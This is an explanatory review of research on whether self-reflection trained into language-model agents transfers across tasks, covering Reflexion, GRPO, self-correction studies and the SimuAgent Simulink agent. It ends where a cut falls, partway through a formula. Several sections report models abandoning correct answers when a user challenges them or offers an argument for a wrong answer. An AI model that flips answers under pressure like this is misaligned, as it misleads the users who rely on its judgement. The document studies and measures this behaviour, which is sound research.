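# Does self-reflection trained into language-model agents carry over to other tasks and domains?

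## What self-reflection is, how it is trained, and what would count as transfer

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. The actions can be commands in a simulated house, web searches, calls to a software tool or edits to code. Agents often fail, and since 2023 much research has tried to make use of these failures through self-reflection, in which the model reviews a failed attempt and writes a note about what went wrong. It then tries again with the note in its prompt. The model that does the task is the actor and the model that writes the note is the reflector, though many systems use one model for both roles, with different prompts.

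Researchers can also train models to reflect, and this usually raises scores on the kind of task used in training. It is much less clear whether the gain carries over to other tasks. That depends on what the training changed, how different the other tasks are, and what feedback the model had to reflect on.

### Attempt, feedback, reflection, retry

Suppose a user asks an agent for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The agent's first version sorts the list and returns the element at the halfway position. In a test on 1, 2, 3 and 4, it returns 3 instead of 2.5. The model receives the code and the test output in its prompt and writes a reflection saying that the function doesn't handle lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle values. It then rewrites the function with the reflection in its prompt, and the new version passes the test.

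The test provided much of the diagnosis by showing which input broke the function and what the output should have been. The reflection is also narrow. A broader note, such as "try both odd and even lengths before submitting", might have helped with other functions, but the loop doesn't require one.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of this loop that most later work starts from. Its system has an actor, an evaluator that scores the attempt, a reflector that turns the score and the record of the attempt into advice, and a memory that holds the last one to three pieces of advice. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change. Everything the agent learns is text in its prompt and is lost when the memory is cleared.

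The gains were large for the time. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the method reached 91% where GPT-4 alone had scored 80%. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials, and the improvement over agents without reflection was 22 percentage points. For programming, the agent wrote up to six unit tests of its own and ran its code against them. Shinn and colleagues then took the parts away one at a time on 50 hard problems in the language Rust:

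| Own tests | Reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Reflection without tests hurt performance because the agent could not tell when its code was already correct and kept editing it. Eight points is only four problems out of 50, so the effect sizes are rough estimates.

The method also failed in some cases. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it scored 77.1% against GPT-4's 80.1%, probably because its self-written tests were unreliable. Of the solutions that passed them, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. Starchat-beta, a weaker open model, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without reflection.

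That last result is one reason to train models to reflect. Prompting a model to reflect can only draw out what it already does, and *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) contrasts this limit with methods that build reflection into the weights. *Reflexion* also did not test transfer to other tasks, since its agent retried the same task until it succeeded or ran out of trials.

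### Two ways of training it in

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights so that it reproduces target text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The targets can be reflections written by people, by a stronger model or by the model itself. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests a minimal version. An agent built on the small model Qwen3.5-4B tries to fix a bug in a software repository, sees the available feedback and writes an account of the attempt. Training then raises the probability of only the account, with the agent's actions included as context. At test time the agent does not reflect.

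After 20 updates of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 767 training problems, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repository issues, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, a gain of 25 issues. A reinforcement-learning run from the same starting model reached 48.0% after 40 updates. SFT solved only six more issues than reinforcement learning, which is a weak basis for ranking the two methods, but it used far less computing time.

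SFT on corrections has a poorer record. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Gemini model on examples in which a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is followed by a right one. With the better of their two basic recipes, the second answer was only 1.8 points more accurate than the first; with the other, it was 14.2 points less accurate. They attribute this to two problems. The model learned to correct the mistakes in the training data, which were no longer the ones it made itself. It also learned to give a good first answer and then barely change it. Light and colleagues partly avoid the first problem by having the model write new reflections on new attempts during training.

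Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no target text. The model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A reflection can be scored by whether the retry that follows it succeeds. When the retry succeeds, *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) rewards only the tokens of the reflection, not those of the successful answer.

### GRPO, with four attempts

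Most of the RL experiments on reflection use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Any RL method has to decide whether a score is good for the task in question. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected score. As Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, explains, GRPO drops that network and has the model attempt the same task several times, so that the group's own average serves as the standard. The advantage of each attempt, the number that decides how training treats it, is

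advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Take four attempts at the median function, with a reward of 1 for code that passes every test and 0 for code that does not. The formulas that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give for right-or-wrong rewards yield these values:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
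|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative advantage. The increase is large when success is rare. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, training caps how far one update can move a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant that removes the division by the standard deviation and an adjustment for answer length, on the grounds that both bias training.

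Two weaknesses of GRPO are reasons to add reflection to it. First, the basic version gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so when one wrong line makes an attempt fail, the correct lines are penalized too. Second, the model learns nothing from a group of four attempts with equal scores. If a model solves a task one time in ten, all four attempts will get the same score in about 66% of groups, nearly always because all four failed. Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with equal scores at 44% for groups of eight on a large collection of mathematics problems.

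A written reflection might help with both, since it can identify the wrong line and state a lesson from a failure. Light and colleagues tested learning from failure on single tasks that the base model had failed 64 times out of 64. After 40 updates on reflections alone, the agent solved one of these tasks in 1.75% of attempts and another in 3.29%. These rates are low, but GRPO had no signal to learn from when every attempt failed.

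### Three things that could carry over

Reports of "transfer" from reflection training can refer to three different things.

The most literal thing that could transfer is the skill of reflecting itself. A model trained to reflect on tool calls might fail a geometry problem, write a better reflection than it would have before training, and solve the problem on the retry. The evidence would be a larger gain from the first attempt to the second than the untrained model shows. But if a checker sends only the failures back for a retry, the score after two attempts cannot fall below the score after one, even if the reflection is useless. A fair test therefore also needs retries without reflection. Shinn and colleagues ran such a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and found that retries without reflection solved none of the failed questions.

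Reflection during training can also improve a model's policy, the RL term for the way it chooses its outputs, even if the finished model no longer reflects. The clearest case is *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026). During training, the model attempts a task, receives feedback, reflects and tries again. RL rewards the attempts and the reflection, and a further SFT step teaches the model to produce the successful second attempt from the original task alone. The finished model answers once. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.87, against 0.06 with ordinary RL. A 7-billion-parameter model from another family scored only 0.20, against 0.04. Both models were tested on the same kind of puzzle they were trained on. Transfer of a better policy would mean a higher first-attempt score on unfamiliar tasks. Ordinary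 RL can also raise that score, so the comparison has to include a model trained with RL but without reflection.

These two can occur together. Bensal and colleagues rewarded only reflections, yet their models also became more accurate on the first attempt, before any reflection. They suspect that training on reflections improves reasoning in general. They report the two attempts separately because a single figure for accuracy after a retry would not have shown the improvement on the first attempt.

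The third candidate is written lessons, where the text itself carries over to a new task and the actor's weights can stay unchanged. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) test this in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*. A reflector reads a batch of attempts and writes a new set of instructions, and the actor then gets one chance at each of a batch of different tasks. A note to look for the fridge when something needs cooling is still useful in the next house, unlike a note that the mug is on desk 1.

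### How far is far?

Test tasks can differ from training tasks in four ways, listed here from the smallest difference to the largest. New instances are tasks of a familiar type with different details, such as a different kitchen or food item. A new task type requires something the agent was not trained to do, such as cooling objects when it practised heating them. A new benchmark changes the setting, the available actions and often the scoring, for example from a dungeon game on a grid to ALFWorld's houses. A new domain changes the subject, for example from household chores to mathematics. Near transfer refers to the smaller differences, and far transfer refers to a new domain. A test is zero-shot if the experiment included no training examples of that kind of task.

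Success on new instances of a task type seen in training is weak evidence of transfer. Shalev and colleagues point out that a reflector trained on one task type could memorise a good set of instructions for it and repeat them at test time without learning anything from the attempts it reads. They therefore hold out whole task types from training.

Authors also use different words for these steps. *DeepSeekMath* trains with RL on questions from two mathematics collections and calls every other benchmark "out-of-domain", although the others in that comparison are also mathematics, some of it in Chinese. Under the steps above, these are new benchmarks in the same domain.

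Eight benchmarks recur in the experiments:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard): 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle that were difficult for the language models of 2022.
- GSM8K: word problems in grade-school arithmetic.
- MATH: problems from high-school mathematics competitions.
- GPQA-Diamond: 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
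- HumanEval: 164 short Python functions to write from a description, with tests to check them.
- MBPP: about a thousand beginner-level Python problems, also with tests.
- ALFWorld: household chores in a text simulation, in six task types such as heating an object and putting it away.

Multiple-choice and arithmetic benchmarks normally allow one answer and give no feedback. So unless the experimenters add a second attempt, a higher MMLU score after reflection training is evidence of a better policy but cannot show that the model reflects better on its failures.

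### What counts as structured feedback

The information behind a reflection limits how good it can be. Structured feedback here means feedback that comes from outside the model, is reliable, and locates the error. Common kinds of feedback have these properties to different degrees.

| Feedback | From outside? | Reliable? | Locates the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests supplied with the task | Yes | Mostly, but thin tests pass wrong code | Yes, by input and expected output |
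| Compiler or simulator errors | Yes | Yes, but a wrong design can still run | Usually, though not always at the cause |
| Pass/fail signal | Yes | As reliable as the checker | No |
| A user's remark | Yes | Varies | Sometimes |
| Self-critique | No | Often not | It names a place, perhaps the wrong one |

In the median example, the model would have learned from a pass/fail signal only that the function failed, and would have had to find the even-length case on its own. A user might have written that the number looked too high, a real but vague clue. SimuAgent, an agent that builds engineering models in the simulation program Simulink, learns from simulator errors, which are similar to unit tests. Tests that the model writes for itself fall between the rows because an external interpreter runs them but the model guesses the expected outputs. Those guesses led to the false passes on MBPP.

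Light and colleagues withheld the final grade from the model as it wrote its reflections, and the trained agent scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the same as with the grade. They attribute this to the record of the attempt, which still included feedback from tests the agent had run along the way. The result shows that reflection training can work without a final grade in a setting with many error messages. It doesn't tell us much about tasks such as writing essays or giving advice, which produce no such messages.

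At the bottom of the scale, the model has only its own evaluation of its answer. Revising an answer on that basis is called intrinsic self-correction. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models are bad at it, and Kumar and colleagues took that finding as their starting point.

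## Correcting answers with and without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of intrinsic self-correction. It tested four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, without further training. The tasks were GSM8K, HotpotQA and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds.

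The loop ran in two versions. In one, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. In the other, a program compared each answer with the reference answer, called an oracle label, and ended the loop as soon as the two matched.

| Model | Task | First answer | After two rounds, no labels | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
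| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Without labels, all six scores were lower after two rounds. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per task (100 for HotpotQA), so its loss on CommonSenseQA amounts to four questions. GPT-3.5's large drop on the same task was measured on 1,221 questions. Huang and colleagues suspect that the request for a review led the model to choose another option, since the wrong options in that task often look relevant. Llama 2 also did badly on arithmetic, falling from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. The prompt's wording made a difference. When asked only to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo lost just half a point on each of its two tasks.

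Earlier papers had reported gains like those in the last column, and Huang and colleagues traced them to the labels. *Reflexion*, for example, used labels on HotpotQA to decide which questions the agent should retry. Such labels keep the agent from changing right answers, and on multiple-choice questions they also eliminate wrong options. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so an agent that guessed at random among the remaining four would correct half its errors in two tries, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5 with labels.

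Anyone who already has the reference answers has little need for the model's answers. But some outside feedback doesn't require having the answer first. For example, a programmer can write a test for a function without having the function.

Huang and colleagues also found two kinds of unfair comparison in earlier work. Some papers compared methods that call the model many times against a single answer. With nine responses each on GSM8K, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over independent answers reached 88.2%. Other papers put instructions in the review prompt that were missing from the first prompt. In a writing task with required words, the model scored 81.8% with a clearer first prompt, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

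### When a second attempt pays

Three numbers determine whether revision raises accuracy. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The right answers that survive make up p(1 − s) of the total, and the repaired ones make up (1 − p)r, so

accuracy afterwards = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r.

Subtracting p gives a change of r(1 − p) − sp, so revision helps only if p is below r ÷ (r + s).

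Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then reviews its answers, fixing 20% of the wrong ones and spoiling 10% of the right ones. It gains four correct answers and loses eight, so its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.76. If a reliable test sends back only the wrong answers for revision, the model keeps all 80 right answers and its accuracy rises to 0.84, even though it is no better at fixing errors. A test that also shows where the error lies might increase the share of errors the model fixes.

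Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the formula is exact for any set of tasks scored before and after revision, and that stronger models need a much higher ratio of r to s to break even. The ratio must be p ÷ (1 − p), which is 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%. Reitich applies the formula to GPT-4's first round of unaided revision on GSM8K, in which the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. Only nine answers were wrong before revision, so GPT-4 could have repaired all nine and still ended with 183 by spoiling 17 right ones. The published totals don't show how many it repaired.

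The formula also complicates any test of transfer, because the effect of revision depends on first-attempt accuracy. With r at 0.2 and s at 0.1, revision raises accuracy only if first-attempt accuracy is below about 67%. A model that carried exactly these rates from one domain to another would therefore improve by revising in a domain where it starts at 50% and get worse in one where it starts at 90%.

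### Finding an error and fixing it

Low accuracy after revision could mean that a model can't tell which answers are wrong, or that it can't improve them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) separated these two explanations. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that change hands. For four of the kinds, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution and almost always agreed. A program did most of the marking for the fifth.

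Five models then had to name the first wrong step or state that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct. When PaLM 2 was given the true location of the first wrong step, wrote a different version of that step and continued from there, it corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step corrected 5% to 22%.

Most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model was given the exact location of the error, so "can correct them" is a generous summary. The method also made wrong up to 11% of the right answers, some of which relied on a faulty step. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at their rates for the object-tracking puzzle, a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6% and one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%.

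Locating an error helps a model correct it only if the location is right. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), models located their own errors in arithmetic problems and then used those locations as hints. GPT-3.5 repaired 45 of 168 errors without the hint and 26 with it. Claude 3 Haiku repaired 43 of 148 without it and 19 with it. A DeepSeek model improved from five to eight, but it had only 30 errors to repair. These are older models, but the risk applies whenever a model confidently identifies the wrong step during reflection.

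### Answers under challenge

A user's doubt is outside feedback, but it may carry no information about whether the answer is right. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Are You Sure?* with their FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average.

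Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. It still lost 6.4 points, because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones and a changed answer can still be wrong. The size of the loss depended heavily on the wording. On average, the models lost 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

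### What still holds for newer models

The title claim of Huang and colleagues is now too broad. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that unaided revision often helps. The clearest gains came on SAT puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. All five models tested on these puzzles improved, by 3 to 30 points. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, so a model can test its own answer against the formula. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, also reports gains with and without outside information, though the gains are steadier with it.

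Results are worse where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 openly available models on three tasks. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a causal-inference task. The repair and spoilage rates behind some of these results differ widely, as the table shows. The rates for Stav and colleagues are calculated from their published breakdown of outcomes. BBEH is a harder successor to BBH, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions.

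| Source | Model and task | Before (p) | Repaired (r) | Spoiled (s) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 43.0% |
| Zhang | Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 88.2% |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Stav and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1, HLE multiple choice | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |

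The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a far smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because it started with so many right answers and so few errors to correct. The smaller model's first score is very low for grade-school arithmetic, and Zhang warns that answer extraction and length limits can distort such figures. DeepSeek's gain on HLE looks more like the result of guessing again than of correction. It lost nearly two thirds of its right answers, and its accuracy rose only because it had so few of them to begin with.

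*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared revision with answering afresh, which Stav and colleagues did not do. It tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on a four-choice mathematics benchmark. Over ten runs, reflection was no better than a fresh answer for four of the models and slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a test of reasoning about time, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.8 points higher with reflection than with a fresh answer. In a smaller test of newer models, accuracy fell after reflection, from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2.

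Tao and colleagues then told the five models only whether each first answer was right. All five scored higher than with unaided reflection, by 1.1 to 7.4 points. Much of the gain came from keeping right answers, which the models did 97% to 99.9% of the time. They were less successful at correcting wrong ones. Ruling out the rejected option and guessing would correct a third of errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but GPT-4o only matched the rate for guessing, and Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large each corrected about 17%.

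These results make the division that Tyen and colleagues drew between finding errors and correcting them less clear-cut. On the mathematics benchmark, models revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly tell which answers were wrong, but they often couldn't produce a better one. The benefit of an outside check has held up well, while the claim that models can correct errors they can't find themselves holds only for some models and tasks.

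Some models also still lose accuracy when challenged, though how much depends on the model and the challenge. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 went from 133 right answers to 67, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 to 132. After "You are wrong!", Claude fell to 49 and GPT-5.2 only to 114. Gemini 3 Pro's score barely changed under either challenge.

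An argument for a wrong answer can make a model abandon a correct one, just as a challenge can. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with their reasoning modes off, showing each an argument for a wrong option after it had answered correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. When the prompt added that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session, the rate rose by an average of 7.1 percentage points. This is a concern for self-reflection, where the model does write the critique itself.

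However, a model that changes its answer after a challenge may have rechecked its work rather than simply given in. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared each challenged conversation with a copy without the challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 received the same uninformative challenges to their answers on arithmetic problems. Sonnet usually responded to most of the polite challenges by redoing the calculation, and at least 84% of its replies with new working ended with the correct answer. Haiku mostly gave in without recalculating, and when the user stated the opposite answer with some confidence, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

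Challenging a weaker model's answers can lower its accuracy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models, when challenged, switched to a wrong answer in about 42% of the cases where they had been right, and reached the right answer in only 12.5% and 14% of the cases where they had been wrong. At those rates, a challenge raises accuracy only if the model was initially right less than roughly 24% of the time.

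### Why training might succeed where prompting fails

A prompting experiment measures r and s for one set of weights and one instruction. The choice of instruction matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same first answers on BoolQ. Prompts that pushed harder for a change did more harm relative to good, and none of the five raised average accuracy. Training could also change r and s because it changes the weights, and the models in these experiments may have had little practice at revising answers. Laban and colleagues suggest that user challenges are rare in training data and appear mostly where the model was wrong, which would teach it to accept them.

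A model can also fairly use reference answers during training, but not at test time, when a real user would not have them. In training, they can teach the model which of its answers to recheck, and the trained model can then work without them.

Tao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a model can't become less uncertain about the right answer by rereading its own, because it receives no new information. This is too strong as a general rule. The text of a SAT puzzle already contains everything needed to check a solution, but the first attempt lacked computation. A second pass adds computation, and training could teach a model to use it for checking. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models already had some of this ability, since they recovered from errors planted in their reasoning.

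Two of the 2023 papers include small training experiments relevant to transfer. Tyen and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2 to locate errors in four of their puzzles and tested it on the fifth, rotating through all five. It beat the much larger prompted model on four of the five puzzles, with an accuracy of 33.6% against 11.0% in the best case. So error-finding carried over to puzzles outside the training set. Accuracy was still far below the 60% to 70% that they estimate the repair method needs to help.

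Laban and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on conversations in which an answer was challenged. The right response was to keep the answer in half of them and to correct it in the rest. After training on one task, the model's accuracy on the test tasks fell by 17 to 19 points when it was challenged, compared with 9.5 points before training. Training on three tasks, mixed with ordinary instruction data, cut the drop to 3.8 points. On the hardest tasks and challenges, which they had kept out of training, the drop shrank from 26.5 points to 12.9. The variety of training tasks seems to have mattered more than the variety of challenges, since adding 40 challenge wordings to the single task did not help.

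A smaller loss doesn't prove better judgement, because, as Laban and colleagues note, a model that never changed its answer would lose nothing but would also fix no errors. The model that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned came close to never changing its answers. Frequent revision is a poor goal too. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compares several trained methods on GSM8K and MATH. Some corrected themselves often but still had low accuracy, while the paper's own method revised less and scored higher.

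## A Simulink modelling agent trained with reflection: SimuAgent

In *SimuAgent*, Liang and Zhao (2026) put reference answers into the reflection step of training. Their agent creates and edits models in Simulink, a program in which engineers draw a physical system as a block diagram and then simulate it. They compare reinforcement learning with and without reflection on these tasks, and also report scores for two other modelling programs and six general benchmarks. The version with reflection scores higher on all of them, with the widest margins in code. Liang and Zhao conclude that reflection is particularly effective where feedback is structured and plentiful.

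### Block diagrams as text

A Simulink model consists of blocks, which can represent a battery, a motor or a mathematical operation, and lines that each join a port on one block to a port on another. One published task is to add a temperature sensor to a fuel cell's cooling system. The agent has to find the right sensor in a large library, connect it to the fuel cell and route its output through a converter block, because the sensor produces a physical signal and the pump control takes an ordinary one as input.

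*SimuGen* (2025) gives two reasons why language models find such work hard. They learn mostly from linear text and struggle with the two-dimensional structure of diagrams, and public Simulink models are scarce. An early system, SLGPT, had only 400 to train on. The length of Simulink files is also a problem. In one example from Liang and Zhao, Simulink's own XML file takes up about 43,000 tokens.

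SimuAgent instead works on a Python dictionary that lists the blocks, their main parameters and the connections, but leaves out positions and styling. In this form, the same example takes about 2,700 tokens. The agent reasons, searches the block library or runs Python code, reads the result and continues until it declares the task finished. Without starting Simulink, a Python checker looks for wrong signal types, parameters out of range and bad wiring. Other code then turns the dictionary into Simulink commands.

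This gives the agent a lot of feedback, but with gaps. In one published failure, the agent had to build a transformer with a rectifier. Its Python ran without errors and it declared the task finished, but Simulink then rejected the model because a command referred to an object that didn't exist. Liang and Zhao also attribute some wiring errors to physical constraints that the Python checker misses.

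SimuBench, built to train and test SimuAgent, contains 5,300 tasks in areas such as control, mechanics, electricity and fluids. Each task involves building a new Simulink model, changing an existing one, or answering a question about one, such as how many ammeters it contains. The actor is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It trains first on systems of up to 12 blocks and then on larger ones, with prompts that encourage it to plan. The second stage includes 200 exercises in which it summarises a Simulink model and rebuilds it from the summary alone.

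### Reflection-GRPO, with eight attempts

Ordinary GRPO would have the agent attempt each task eight times and compare the eight rewards. Reflection-GRPO, or ReGRPO, splits the eight attempts into two subgroups of four:

1. The agent makes four attempts with the normal prompt, and each receives a reward between 0 and 1.
2. For every failed attempt, the same model reads what it did, compares this with the reference answer and writes a reflection of under 150 words.
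3. The agent makes four more attempts. Each of them may receive one of the reflections, drawn at random, in its prompt.
4. Training computes the advantages from all eight rewards together and updates the model.

An attempt in step 3 is likely to receive a reflection early in training and becomes less likely to later. Once performance is stable, the designers can switch reflection off, which leaves plain GRPO.

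If rewards were only 1 or 0 and the agent couldn't solve a task unaided, eight ordinary attempts would all score 0 and the agent would learn nothing from them. If reflections allowed two of the second four attempts to succeed, those two would get an advantage of +1.73 and the six failures would get −0.58, so the agent could learn from the difference. The effect in SimuAgent is probably milder because its rewards are graded, so eight failures will rarely all get the same score. For building tasks, the rewards include similarity to the reference model, completeness, whether the model runs and whether the agent used its tools successfully.

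The shared average also has a drawback, because successful aided attempts raise the standard for unaided ones. Suppose two of eight unaided attempts would succeed. With plain GRPO, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If reflections raise the number of successes to four, the mean rises to 0.5, so an unaided success gets only +1.00 and an unaided failure gets −1.00.

As in GRPO, each update depends on how much more or less likely the new weights make each token than the old weights did. In ReGRPO, that ratio is

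P_new(token | task, reflection, earlier tokens) ÷ P_old(token | task, reflection, earlier tokens).

For an unaided attempt, the reflection is an empty string. The sum covers only tokens that the model wrote during its attempts. It excludes tool output and the reflection, which appears only in the prompt. Bensal and colleagues instead rewarded only the reflection.

In ReGRPO, the model writes reflections to get better attempts to learn from, and only the attempts are used to update its weights. ReGRPO therefore doesn't directly train the skill of reflecting. If anything carries over to other tasks, it should be the policy learned from those attempts.

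### The reference answer in the reflection prompt

The instruction for step 2 gives the model the reference answer, tells it that its own response was different, and asks which part of the reasoning or tool use most likely caused the discrepancy. The reflection must be specific and must not include or mention the reference answer. A keyword filter provides some further protection against leaks. If the model has no reasonable idea, it writes "None".

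For a building task, the reference answer is a list of blocks and connections. A language model that left out the converter in the temperature-sensor task could compare its work with that list and write a reflection like this invented one: "A physical signal needs conversion before it reaches the pump control." This follows the rule against quoting the answer, but the model can still learn from it which block was missing and where it goes in the next attempt. The reflection gives more information than a Simulink error message, which covers only what went wrong in the Simulink model as built.

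Plain GRPO also uses the reference answer, but only to calculate a reward. ReGRPO turns it into written advice as well. Comparing the two therefore measures the combined effect of reflecting and of having the reference answer in view. Separating them would require a version in which the model reflects on simulator errors alone, or one in which a program lists the differences from the reference and the model writes no reflection, but Liang and Zhao tested neither.

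The finished agent cannot reflect in this way because it works without reference answers. *SAMULE* (2025) also relies on reference outputs for its reflections during training, but it then trains a separate model to write reflections from the attempt alone, and the agent can use that model at test time. SimuAgent has no such model, and its test scores come from an agent that was trained with hints and tested without them.

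### What reflection added on Simulink tasks

After training, the agent solved 51.89% of the SimuBench test tasks, compared with 25.29% for the same agent before training. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, reached 50.45% when it read the XML files. Liang and Zhao then changed how often the second subgroup received reflections during training:

| Reflection during training | Building | Editing | Questions | Average |
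|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent at first, then fading | 30.06% | 55.11% | 64.11% | 51.89% |
| Half the time throughout | 27.97% | 54.45% | 60.87% | 49.93% |
| None (plain GRPO) | 27.37% | 54.66% | 58.02% | 48.84% |
| Every time | 27.58% | 48.20% | 57.56% | 46.25% |

Reflection on the fading schedule added 3.05 points, a small part of the total improvement of 26.60. Plain GRPO produced the other 23.55. Other choices mattered more than reflection. Skipping the first stage of training lowered the score by 7.51 points, and removing the extra rewards for format and tool use lowered it by 5.67. Still, 3 points is a useful gain in this setting, since replacing the model with one twice the size added only 0.89.

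Training with reflection every time scored 2.59 points lower than training with none. The model may have come to depend on a hint that is missing at test time, since training on an aided attempt directly makes good actions more likely when the hint is in the prompt, but only indirectly when it isn't. The harsher standard for unaided attempts could also have contributed. Neither explains why almost all of the loss was in editing tasks. Liang and Zhao don't test for a cause, but their result shows that more reflection in training can produce a weaker agent.

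They also plot the number of reflections per task, which falls steadily, and take this as a sign that the agent needs less deliberation as it improves. But the training schedule lowers the number by design, and the agent also writes fewer reflections because it fails less often, so the curve is not evidence that the model has learned when to reflect. The trained agent was still weak at judging its own progress. Of the 673 test tasks it failed, 12.5% went wrong because it stopped too early, for example after a tool error.

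How much of the 3.05 points could be chance? The test set has 1,400 tasks, so the gain is about 43 tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of pairs of models and found a convenient rule. When two models answer the same N questions once each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is close to the standard error of a single score,

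√(p(1 − p) ÷ N),

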